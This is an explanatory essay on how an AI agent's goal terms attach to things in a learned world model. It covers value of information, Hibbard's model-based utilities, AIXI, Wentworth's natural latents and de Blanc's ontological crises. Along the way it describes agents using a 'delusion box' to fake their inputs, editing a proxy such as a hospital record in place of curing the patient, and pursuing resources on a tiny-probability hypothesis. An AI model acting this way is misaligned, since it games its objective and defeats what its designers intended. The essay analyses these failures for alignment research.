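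According to Torsell, Good wrote his three-page note in response to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957 about why a gambler should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The gambler may know only that a champion jockey will ride a certain horse, or may also know many other things about the race, and each body of evidence supports some probability that the horse will win. Good answered that the gambler can expect to bet better with more evidence. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had proved a version in 1954.

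Good also had to explain why people should use evidence they already have. He treated such evidence as a kind of record, and he counted consulting the record as another observation. An agent with an unread launch log in its memory therefore has the same reason to read the log as to look at the stars.

Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is free only if getting it requires no money, time or lost opportunities, and they stress that its benefit exists only in expectation. In 8 launches out of 100, the star reading will mislead the agent into abandoning the right planet, while in another 18 it will keep the agent from shielding the wrong one. That is a net gain of 10 launches in 100, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.10 in utility for the reading.

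A random fault can cause reversals at the same rate as the camera, but the agent would evaluate it very differently beforehand. Suppose there is no camera, but there is a 26% chance that a memory error will rewrite the resolution rule so that it always returns B. The agent will shield B as often as it would with the camera. But the error is no more likely when B is the correct referent than when A is, so the agent's expected utility, by its present values, is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 0.644, compared with 0.90 with the camera.

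This contrast isn't a complete test of drift either, because an agent may expect to benefit from a real change in its values, such as acquiring the desire for retribution that Omohundro discussed. The only difference between learning and drift that holds in every case is that learning leaves the agent's utilities unchanged.

### An agent with planet A locked in

Now suppose the goal is simply "planet A", so shielding A has an expected utility of 1 whatever the stars look like. After a B reading, this agent also believes it probably started up on B, but it still shields A. It would give up nothing to get the reading.

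The agent isn't being irrational or ignoring Good's theorem, because the same action is best for it whatever the result. Both agents also keep their utility functions. In the agent with the dated term, the rule and the utility of every world are stable, but its opinion about the referent and its choice of planet can change. In the agent with A locked in, the referent and the choice are stable as well. Which of them serves its designers better depends on what the designers wanted, and the following probabilities of success use the same initial odds:

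| | Designers want the launch planet shielded | Designers want A shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the dated term | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Agent with A locked in | 0.80 | 1 |

If the designers wrote "planet A" only because most of their agents start up there, they have given up one success in ten for behaviour that looks more dependable. An engineer who must install one of these agents without knowing what the designers meant should choose the dated term only if she is more than about 72% confident that they meant the launch planet.

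The agent with the dated term can also look like one that cares about both planets. Suppose a second agent assigns a utility of 0.8 to a shield over A and 0.2 to a shield over B, wherever it started up. The two agents make the same choices about where to put the shield until new evidence arrives. But a free star reading is worth 0.10 to the agent with the dated term and nothing to the other.

Even this difference would disappear if no conceivable observation could resolve the agent's uncertainty about a value term. Arbital describes an agent whose correct utility function depends on a coin toss inside a sealed box, which explosives then destroy. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will act as though it had a fixed utility function that gives half the weight to each of the two candidate functions.

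### Conditions on the agent and its evidence

The argument assumes that the agent will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, and that it expects to do so. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner has good reason not to observe anything. If a wiring fault made the agent in the hangar treat each reading as its opposite, looking would reduce its expected utility from 0.80 to 0.10. The probability it assigned to A after looking would also average about 0.48 instead of 0.8, so an inspector could detect the fault from the agent's beliefs alone.

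The evidence doesn't have to be certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended Good's result to an observer who sees something too unclearly to be sure of it and only adjusts its probability. Skyrms drops nearly every assumption about how the belief changes, but still requires the agent to trust the change in advance. If the agent supposes that it will end up 70% confident of B, then on that supposition it should already be 70% confident of B.

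Imprecision is more troublesome when an agent doesn't know exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings, whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction down to the true one and its two neighbours. One bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, and another does the same for even numbers. Without looking, a gambler should take neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, so he becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even and buys the losing bet. The same thing happens at every position, so taking the free glance guarantees that he loses 60 cents.

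The example assumes that the gambler can't tell which three positions are still possible after his glance. Otherwise, he could work out that the hand is on the middle one. Ahmed and Salow accept that this assumption is controversial. The agent in the hangar does not face this problem, because it can tell whether its reading points to A or to B.

Looking must also not change the facts that the decision depends on. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. A subtler problem arises when looking is itself evidence about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and a reliable predictor has put a million into an opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take the opaque box alone. Suppose she offers the player a look inside first. Under evidential decision theory,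 which rates actions by what they are evidence for, he should refuse, because he knows that after looking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and this would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

Causal decision theory, which rates actions by what they bring about, has difficulties of its own. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a player can look out of the window before choosing one of two boxes. A predictor has put a dollar into the black box if she predicted that he would look, and two dollars into the white box if she predicted that he wouldn't. The player thinks each prediction equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box and can expect a dollar. If he looks, he becomes confident that she predicted it and takes the black box, which he values at only 50 cents before looking. Schwarz therefore concludes that Good's theorem doesn't hold in general.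 In the hangar, the two decision theories agree because neither looking at the stars nor choosing a planet affects where the agent started up, and the only evidence they provide about that location is the reading itself.

Three other conditions are specific to value terms. First, the list of hypotheses must be complete. If the agent started up on planet C but gives C a probability of zero, no reading can raise that probability by Bayes' rule. Second, the agent must be unable to alter the referent, or it may have the motive for manipulation that Armstrong discusses. Third, there must be one agent and one date. Without the words "at launch", a flight from A to B would change which planet counts, even if the agent had always known its location.

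## How a value term is matched to something in a learned world model

The designers of the agent in the hangar built planets into its world model, so it didn't have to find them there. An agent that learns its model from data needs a procedure to match "the planet I am on at launch" to one or more of the model's unlabelled quantities. That procedure becomes part of the agent's resolution rule, and a mistake in it can misdirect the agent no matter how well it learns.

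### Learn first, match later

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed a design for such agents that was meant to prevent self-delusion. It responded to Ring and Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. They argued that agents that seek rewards or goals defined by their observations will use the box to give themselves the best observations.

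Hibbard's remedy was to make utility depend on the agent's model of the world. He took the idea from his concern for his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness by that belief. Because he cared about them, he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would leave him ignorant of how they were.

The design has two stages. Until a time step M, the agent follows a training utility function, which makes it explore and learn. It looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, meaning the program with the highest value of

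P(h | q) × ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that the program q would produce the history h. ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which halves with every extra bit of length, so the agent prefers short explanations.

After M, the agent searches the program for something that fits a specification its designers wrote in advance. The specification can be a description, a set of photographs, a table of numbers or almost anything else. The agent then adopts its mature utility function,

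u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the program's internal states and u_q assigns a utility to each one. As in the hangar, the agent averages over the things it cannot see. It can choose M itself by checking how well it predicts, and it can return to learning later on.

### A world with three switches

Hibbard's first example is a world with three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the value that s just had, and v takes the value that r just had. Switch s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on and turns off otherwise, except that one time in a hundred it does the opposite. The agent sees two lights, which normally show s and v. It also has a delusion box, which lets it disconnect the lights from the switches and set them however it likes.

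The specification describes the variable in the environment that neither light shows. At each step the agent makes a guess and gets a utility of 1 if the guess equals that variable and 0 otherwise.

The agent has to infer that there is a third switch. While the lights are connected, they mostly run through a cycle of seven steps, and two switches have only four joint settings, which is too few to track a position in that cycle. If the agent disconnects the lights for a few steps and then reconnects them, the cycle usually resumes at the step it would have reached anyway, so something other than the lights must be tracking the position. Hibbard argues that after enough training, the agent will very probably learn a model with three switches and the right rules. The specification then fits only one of the three switches, r.

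According to his Proposition 3, an agent with this model and utility function will never disconnect the lights. Its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right. Since r equals the value of s one step earlier, the agent knows r exactly as long as it keeps watching the lights. If it disconnects them, it has to extrapolate from its last true reading. It then can't see the one-in-a-hundred exceptions, and as these accumulate, its guesses become little better than chance.

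This result depends on what the procedure matches the specification to. If it had matched the specification to the first light instead of to r, the same agent with the same model would have chosen the delusion box. The agent can predict that light correctly 99 times in 100 if it leaves the lights connected, and every time if it disconnects them and sets the first light to equal its guess.

Hibbard acknowledges that he shows only by example that such agents avoid self-delusion. He also notes that in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe.

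Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match several things in the learned model or nothing at all, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. He expects designers who build agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write workable specifications. His example is a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy". But this assumes that the agent already has an algorithm for finding John Smith and his health in a model nobody has seen yet, and that algorithm would have to solve most of the matching problem.

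### Why AIXI has nowhere to look for diamonds

The three-switch model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others and on their earlier values. An agent can test each variable in the list against the specification, but it can't do this with other kinds of model because they have no such list.

The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every program that could turn its actions into the inputs it receives, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for finding out which problems would remain with unlimited computing power.

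Suppose designers want AIXI to make diamonds instead of collecting reward. They can define the goal precisely, as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but they cannot tell AIXI where in its hypotheses to count those atoms. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and outputs predictions of what AIXI will observe, such as the bits from a webcam. Only the program's inputs and outputs have a fixed meaning, and it can calculate the predictions in any way. One program may store the position of every atom. Another may simulate a huge universe in which a civilization evolves and devotes itself to predicting webcam footage. If both predict the webcam equally well, both are good hypotheses. To count diamonds in the second one, a procedure would have to find the civilization and work out how its members think, and even then it would succeed only if they had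 kept a count of diamonds.

The designers do know the format of the webcam bits, so they could instead reward AIXI for pictures of diamonds. AIXI would then get the most reward by putting a photograph of a diamond in front of the webcam.

A more transparent class of models would let the designers search a model for what a value term refers to. If every hypothesis has to be a network of causes and effects, a procedure can search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It can also search by structure, such as for a kind of object that bonds to four others of its own kind. The procedure could repeat either search whenever the model changes.

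Both approaches have weaknesses. Pictures of diamonds have many causes, including lamps, jewellers and cut glass. A network with a transparent structure can still be opaque if it predicts the world best by using its variables as memory cells for some other program. Designers could go further and allow only models made of atoms, which would make diamonds easy to find, but the agent could then not accept any physics in which atoms are not fundamental.

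### The pointers problem

AIXI is a hard case because nobody can read its model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described a difficulty on the human side, which is that what people care about is also defined inside a model, their own.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes directly. For example, eyes register light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly a function of such variables. He models the human as a perfectly rational expected utility maximizer to show that this does not result from human irrationality.

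Two facts about values make this matching difficult. People care about how things really are, not just about their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, though she will never find out. But the inputs to her values can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. The inputs are high-level things that seem to be in the world but are defined in her head. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these inputs, and what "correspond" means here.

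An AI that wants to help a person will repeat her mistakes if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses its own, that model may not contain the things her utility function takes as inputs.

Wentworth gives an example of how an AI could match a value term to the wrong thing without any ill will. The AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks worlds low if their news broadcasts show mass graves, but she doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no reporter found them. The AI concludes that she wants massacres kept out of the news.

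The agent could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. But she can't foresee all their consequences, and her model of the world may not include some of the actions, just as a premodern thinker's would not have included genetic engineering. Watching her choices is not enough either, because the agent can't learn from them how she values the happiness of people they cannot affect.

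Some latent variables clearly have counterparts. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer who examines one tree learns something about the next. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a radically different model could recognize this pattern. "Ghost" probably has no counterpart.

### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. One possible answer is that the AI has nothing to do if ghosts don't exist. A follow-up to his post makes the example harder in stages.

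Suppose a woman lights incense for ghosts and has many other values that don't involve them. When she learns that ghosts don't exist, she loses only one reason to light incense. She will still protect her family, and an AI that helps her can adapt as easily as she does.

Suppose the ghosts of her ancestors are at the centre of her ethics. She believes that she should be honest, work hard and not murder her relatives because the ghosts would otherwise be unhappy. The AI can still handle this if she has settled views about how to live in a world without ghosts, even if she has never put them into words, because it can try to learn those views along with the rest.

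In the hardest version, she has no such views. The discovery would throw her beliefs into confusion. She would eventually settle on some way of living, but she doesn't now trust that it would be a good one. An AI that could predict her reaction perfectly would still lack an answer, because she wouldn't accept the prediction as a guide to what she values. She would first want to become wiser and think the matter over.

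Only the last version goes beyond ordinary learning, because in it she has no ranking of fully described outcomes without ghosts that she would endorse, so an AI has nothing to preserve. In the other two, she already ranks these outcomes and learns from the evidence only that she is in one of them.

The follow-up also considers depression, a borderline case for matching. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI tracks all the symptoms and the links between them but has no variable for depression itself. Trying to convince people that it had cured depression would be a mistake, and falling back on the cruder human model would waste the AI's knowledge.

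One option is to look for the best translation between the two models, though there may not be a good one. The follow-up proposes instead that the AI use whatever model people would expect, by their own standards, to track depression well. Patients already do something like this when they trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own. The AI's estimate should match the truth as people conceive of it, not just their estimate, which the AI could match by fooling them. This proposal helps when no exact counterpart exists, but it relies on people being able to recognize expertise they don't have.

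### What each kind of match does to behaviour

Hibbard's example of John Smith can illustrate the possible outcomes. Suppose an agent has one dose of medicine and the goal that John Smith be healthy. It has learned a detailed model of Smith's town.

If exactly one thing in the model fits, and it is the right one, the agent is in the same position as the agent in the hangar. Whatever it finds out about John Smith is then ordinary learning.

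If the town has two John Smiths, the agent's behaviour depends on how the procedure handles ties. Suppose it treats which man the designers meant as a question of fact, and gives the older one a probability of 0.6. Assuming the medicine works, the agent can then expect a utility of 0.6 from treating him and 1 if it asks the designers first, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 to ask. If the procedure instead picks the first John Smith on the list, the agent will see no reason to ask, because its utility function assigns 1 to treating that man even if he is the wrong one. A procedure that reports ties is therefore much safer than one that breaks them silently.

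If nothing in the model matches the term, because John Smith died before the agent arrived, the outcome depends on a default the designers may never have considered. The agent may stop, or search the model indefinitely. If the procedure assigns the same utility to every outcome, only the rest of the goal affects the agent's choices. An agent that also had the goal of saving electricity would then act only on that goal, by switching off lights.

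An agent can keep acting on a value even when it thinks the thing it values probably doesn't exist. If it cares only about John Smith and thinks there is one chance in a hundred that he is alive, it will act as though he certainly were, because nothing it does matters to it if he is dead. Likewise, someone who cared only about ghosts would keep serving them as long as she thought they might exist.

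A match to a proxy is the hardest to notice because it looks like a success. Suppose the procedure matches the term "John Smith's health" to his hospital record. As long as the record is accurate, the agent will treat him as the designers hoped. But like the chess robot with its register of games won, the agent will change the record if that is easier than curing him.

Hibbard's defence against self-delusion doesn't prevent this. It gives the agent a reason to accurately track the variable the procedure found, and the record is a real thing in the world, so the agent will know exactly what the record contains. The agent's designers could find the mistake by asking it to rank two fully described outcomes, one in which the man is healthy but his record is bad, and one in which he is sick but his record is good.

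Proxies can also mislead people who study living things. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. A molecule on its surface gains phosphate groups when it senses sugar and loses them at a steady rate, so the number of phosphates rises as the bacterium swims towards a sugar cube. If the sugar stays at a high level, the number falls back to its baseline, so it tracks whether the sugar is increasing rather than how much there is. An observer who had watched only bacteria swimming towards a sugar cube might wrongly match the number to the amount of sugar.

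### Do different learners form the same concepts?

Matching a value term to something in a learned world model would be much easier if any good learner ended up with roughly the concepts that people have. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes to Wentworth a version of this idea, in which some compact summaries of the world capture what is relevant for prediction and a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on them. If a very strong form of the hypothesis is true, we might get "alignment by default", because a system that had only learned to predict its data would already contain a simple representation of what people value.

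*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists some evidence that different learners converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate referents before they hear the words. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can recognize, and engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks. But this evidence doesn't guarantee convergence. As the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures.

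The paper looks for conditions that do provide a guarantee. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers. She can be sure if hers meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
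- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine the latent variable.

Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a variable that meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk provides no further information about a distant one.

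The theorem assumes that Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, so it must contain anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable on their own. They therefore have Alice's variable in common, and Bob's variable must contain it.

The conditions are also necessary, given that Alice's own variable mediates. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's variable can then be recovered from Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. Bob could also choose X₂, so the redundancy condition requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable on their own.

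The planet in the hangar example comes close to being a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be readings from two star cameras, each wrong one time in ten. Given the planet, the errors are independent, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds only approximately, because one reading isn't enough to be certain which planet it is. The theorem covers approximate redundancy and limits how uncertain someone who knows Bob's variable can be about Alice's.

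With one reading from each camera, the limit is about 0.73 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, because the initial uncertainty about the planet, at odds of four to one, is only 0.72 bits. If each camera takes five readings with independent errors, the limit falls to about 0.07 bits, so Bob's model must contain nearly everything needed to tell A from B. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest dividing 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two batches of 500.

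*Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects these results to the pointers problem. If a person cares about a natural latent over things that she and an AI predict equally well, and the AI's model explains what those things have in common, then that model contains the information needed to recover the latent. There is no such guarantee for AIXI's arbitrary programs.

But the theorem doesn't provide a method for recovering it. Bob's latent variable may be a raw camera recording. A clever enough analyst could work out the planet from it, but Bob may have nothing resembling the concept of a planet. Each agent's variable can be worked out from the other's only if Bob's is also natural. Even then, as Wentworth and Lorell note, the agents have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

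Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a fact that can be determined from each observation alone and that accounts for everything the observations have in common. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining, such as whether a smile is sincere. The theorem guarantees nothing about such things, which include much of what people would most want an AI to get right.

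Wentworth also conceded in that discussion that the theorems aren't always robust when the two agents' predictions agree only approximately, although they tolerate small errors in the mediation and redundancy conditions. He mentioned another version of the theory that partly avoids this problem. The limitation is still serious, since a highly capable AI would be useful largely because it predicts better than people do.

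The theory is also incomplete for concepts that leave only probabilistic traces in each observation. A proof had been announced that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, an approximate version of the stricter kind exists too. A fatal flaw was later found in the proof, which reopened the question.

Some critics reject the broader hypothesis, for example in *Abstractions are not Natural*. One objection is that today's AI systems learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at a scale that suits human senses. If these systems form human-like concepts, their shared data may be the reason, and a system that learned from very different data might form other concepts. This objection considerably weakens the evidence from neural networks, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the agents make the same predictions about the same observations.

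Another objection is that the world contains too many natural latents. Every obscure species of microbe may provide one, and the mathematics gives no way to pick out the ones that matter to people. Defenders can reply that some latents are natural over far larger regions of the world than others and should be considered first. But the size of that region is a poor guide to how much a latent matters. The temperature of a planet's atmosphere is natural over a much larger region than John Smith's health, and an agent meant to look after him still needs someone to tell it which of the two to care about.

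## What happens when the agent's categories are replaced

A value term stays matched to a learned model only while the agent keeps using that model. If it adopts a new ontology, the new ontology may not contain the thing the agent's utility function refers to.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent taught classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new model may not include them. The agent is now in an ontological crisis because its utility function still uses the ontology it has replaced.

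The agent in the hangar had an easier problem, because its utility function already covered every world it considered possible. In an ontological crisis, the agent has probabilities for the new states but no utilities to multiply them by. A state with no utility has no place in the agent's ranking, unlike a state with a utility of 0, which ranks below a state with a utility of 1 and above one with a utility of −1. More evidence of the usual kind can't supply the missing utilities, because Bayes' rule revises only probabilities.

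De Blanc mentions that designers can avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal entirely in terms of its inputs, as AIXI's designer did. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. But he finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent may manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world as its builders wanted.

### The corridor with a fifth cell

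His own proposal is to translate the utility function into the new ontology. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old ontology and O₁ the set of states in the new one. The old utility function U assigns a number to each state in O₀. If a map φ takes each new state to an old one, the agent can evaluate a new state s by finding φ(s) and looking up its utility:

(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s)).

The map φ runs from new states to old ones because only the old states have utilities. A new state s often has no exact counterpart, so φ usually returns a probability for each old state. The utility of s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

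To find φ, de Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He wants φ to depend only on this structure, not on the states' names, and to be close to a one-to-one correspondence when the two models are nearly the same. He therefore fits φ together with a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ even though it may not be a true inverse.

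A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. Start with a new state, translate it into the old ontology, predict the effect of action x there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should give the right sensor readings. In symbols, the best φ and φ⁻¹ are those that minimize

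Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero when they match. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

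The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which improves a random first guess in small steps, and kept the best result of 10 runs. The two cells at the left of the new corridor translated to the two at the left of the old one, and likewise on the right. The new middle cell translated to old cell 2 with a probability of 0.503 and to old cell 3 with a probability of 0.496. Three possible goals then have these utilities in the new corridor:

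| Goal in the old corridor | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end (cell 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand in either middle cell (2 or 3) | 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

The first row comes from the paper. The other two are new calculations that apply the published matrix to goals that aren't in the paper.

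The goal at the right end transfers cleanly, and the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. (De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought.)

The goal at cell 2 is harder to translate. In the old corridor, cell 2 was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 2 fits the first description and cell 3 fits the second, so someone has to decide which description mattered. The translation gives cell 2 a value of 1 and cell 3 a value of 0.503. This affects behaviour if the agent is in new cell 3 and the floor is so slippery that a step to the left takes it to cell 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to cell 1. Stepping has an expected value of only 0.4, so the agent stays in cell 3, even though its designers may consider that cell worthless. The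 0.503 reflects how similarly the cells behave, not the probability that the designers would have been happy with cell 3.

The third row helps explain the trouble. The agent's sensors distinguish the ends from the middle, so a goal of being somewhere in the middle transfers almost perfectly. The sensors don't distinguish old cell 2 from old cell 3, so the fit has to separate those two cells by movement alone, and even the best map does this inaccurately. For example, an agent that steps right from new cell 2 arrives in new cell 3, but the translated old model gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.283 and cell 4 a probability of 0.715.

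De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies. It also doesn't cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt and asks which changes to a model leave its answers unchanged. Part of the answer, as the corridor example shows, is that it depends on the goal.

### An agent that cannot give up atoms

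The corridor agent adopts a new ontology and then has to repair its goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that can't do either. This agent, AIXI-atomic, is a variant of AIXI whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The designers can therefore tell the agent to count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of that type, which they couldn't do with plain AIXI.

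The example makes generous assumptions. The agent has unlimited computing power, and the simulated physics fits everything the programmers had observed when they built the agent. Every simulated universe contains the agent's computer, and the agent knows how to turn simulated light on its webcam into the bits the webcam would send.

If AIXI-atomic runs in our universe, it will eventually see the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A physicist would conclude that atoms consist of smaller things, but AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses include anything smaller than an atom. The simplest explanation left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam.

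The agent then tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. The diamonds in a jeweller's window don't count, because on this hypothesis they are only data in a simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do next.

The agent followed Bayes' rule throughout, and its utility function never changed or became undefined, so an inspector would find all the signs of ordinary learning. But the designers wanted diamonds in the world they live in, and they have no reason to expect any, even with the utility function unchanged.

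AIXI-atomic behaves just like an agent that believes in quarks but is indifferent to everything that happens in universes made of them. Suppose this second agent gives such universes a total probability of q, and assigns the same utility, c, to every outcome in them. The expected utility of an action a is then

q × c + (1 − q) × EU(a | a universe of classical atoms).

No action affects q, so the first term can't influence the choice. Even if q is 0.999999, the agent chooses based only on the remaining one-in-a-million possibility, like the agent that keeps acting for John Smith's benefit when he is almost certainly dead.

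*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of the ways an ontological crisis might go wrong. Armstrong thought the worst case was an AI whose new utility function resembled the old one plus a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect. He rated the danger as low if the crisis scrambled the function so thoroughly that the AI could no longer influence the function's value. The AIXI-atomic case suggests that this low rating is safe only if the AI has no chance at all of influencing that value. An agent that sees a one-in-a-million chance of achieving something by its own standards still has a reason to gather resources and try.

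Arbital expects a realistic agent to meet the problem well before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Such an agent would describe the world at several levels, thinking in terms of wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. Its utility function would have to keep working as the agent reorganized those levels.

### Agents that never meet the crisis

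AIXI-atomic suggests an objection to the idea of an ontological crisis, which requires an agent to replace its ontology while its goal still uses the old one. A standard Bayesian agent starts with its beliefs and goals in the same ontology and cannot leave it, so every state it considers possible has a utility. Surprising evidence will either confuse the agent more and more or lead it to explain the evidence in the old terms.

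This is correct about such agents, but it isn't reassuring, because the new breakdown may be harder for designers to notice than the old one. A better way to avoid the crisis is to give the agent a wider ontology from the start. De Blanc envisages programmers writing a utility function for one ontology they understand, then using a program to translate it into every other ontology the agent might adopt, before they turn the agent on. The agent could then learn that the corridor has five cells just as the agent in the hangar learns where it started up. Translation would still be difficult, but the programmers would face the difficulties while they could still inspect the results. They would also have to think of the right ontology in advance, which the programmers of AIXI-atomic failed to do.

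A commenter on Arbital's page had a different doubt. The diamond example is so simple that it tempts designers to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, but nobody thinks that would work for a realistic goal. An agent would have to learn from experience what a word such as "programmer" refers to. If the agent adopted a new physics, the mechanism that first taught it the word could teach it again, or its beliefs about the referent might adjust along with its beliefs about physics. According to the commenter, Bostrom had independently reached the same view and considered it a serious objection.

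The reply works well for familiar cases. People who had learned the word "gold" from rings and coins did not have to relearn it when physicists discovered the nucleus. The reply also eases a worry about agents that ask their programmers for help. If an agent's definition says that programmers consist of carbon atoms, and it can find only quantum fields, it won't know whom to ask. An agent that learned to recognize programmers by their conversation would not have this problem. But the agent's earlier lessons don't cover the cases that a new theory reveals, and its learning mechanism will classify those somehow, whether or not anyone has thought about them.

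### Rescuing the utility function

When a diamond maximizer learns about nuclear physics, its designers want it to identify carbon atoms as atoms whose nuclei contain six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for attaching an old value term to something in a new ontology, and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That claim is slightly overstated, because de Blanc's method is a formula for very small worlds.

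Another question is why an agent should rebind its values at all. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses this using an imaginary species whose members value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and merely believing that it was wouldn't satisfy them. Their scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but members of the species feel nothing when they picture particles bouncing around.

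People who learn that heat is the motion of particles could conclude that heat is an illusion, and that the universe contains only cold particles that produce a false sensation of warmth. Or they could conclude that heat is real and that they have found out what it is made of. They would then train themselves to imagine warmth whenever they think of fast-moving particles. The second response rescues the utility function, so someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter will still prefer it.

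Both groups accept the same physics, which shows only that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. Those who conclude that "there is no such thing as heat" are adding a value claim, that only basic heat is worth having. Arbital also takes a position on value. It recommends as a default that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X, unless they have some other reason not to. This norm does not predict what any particular agent will do.

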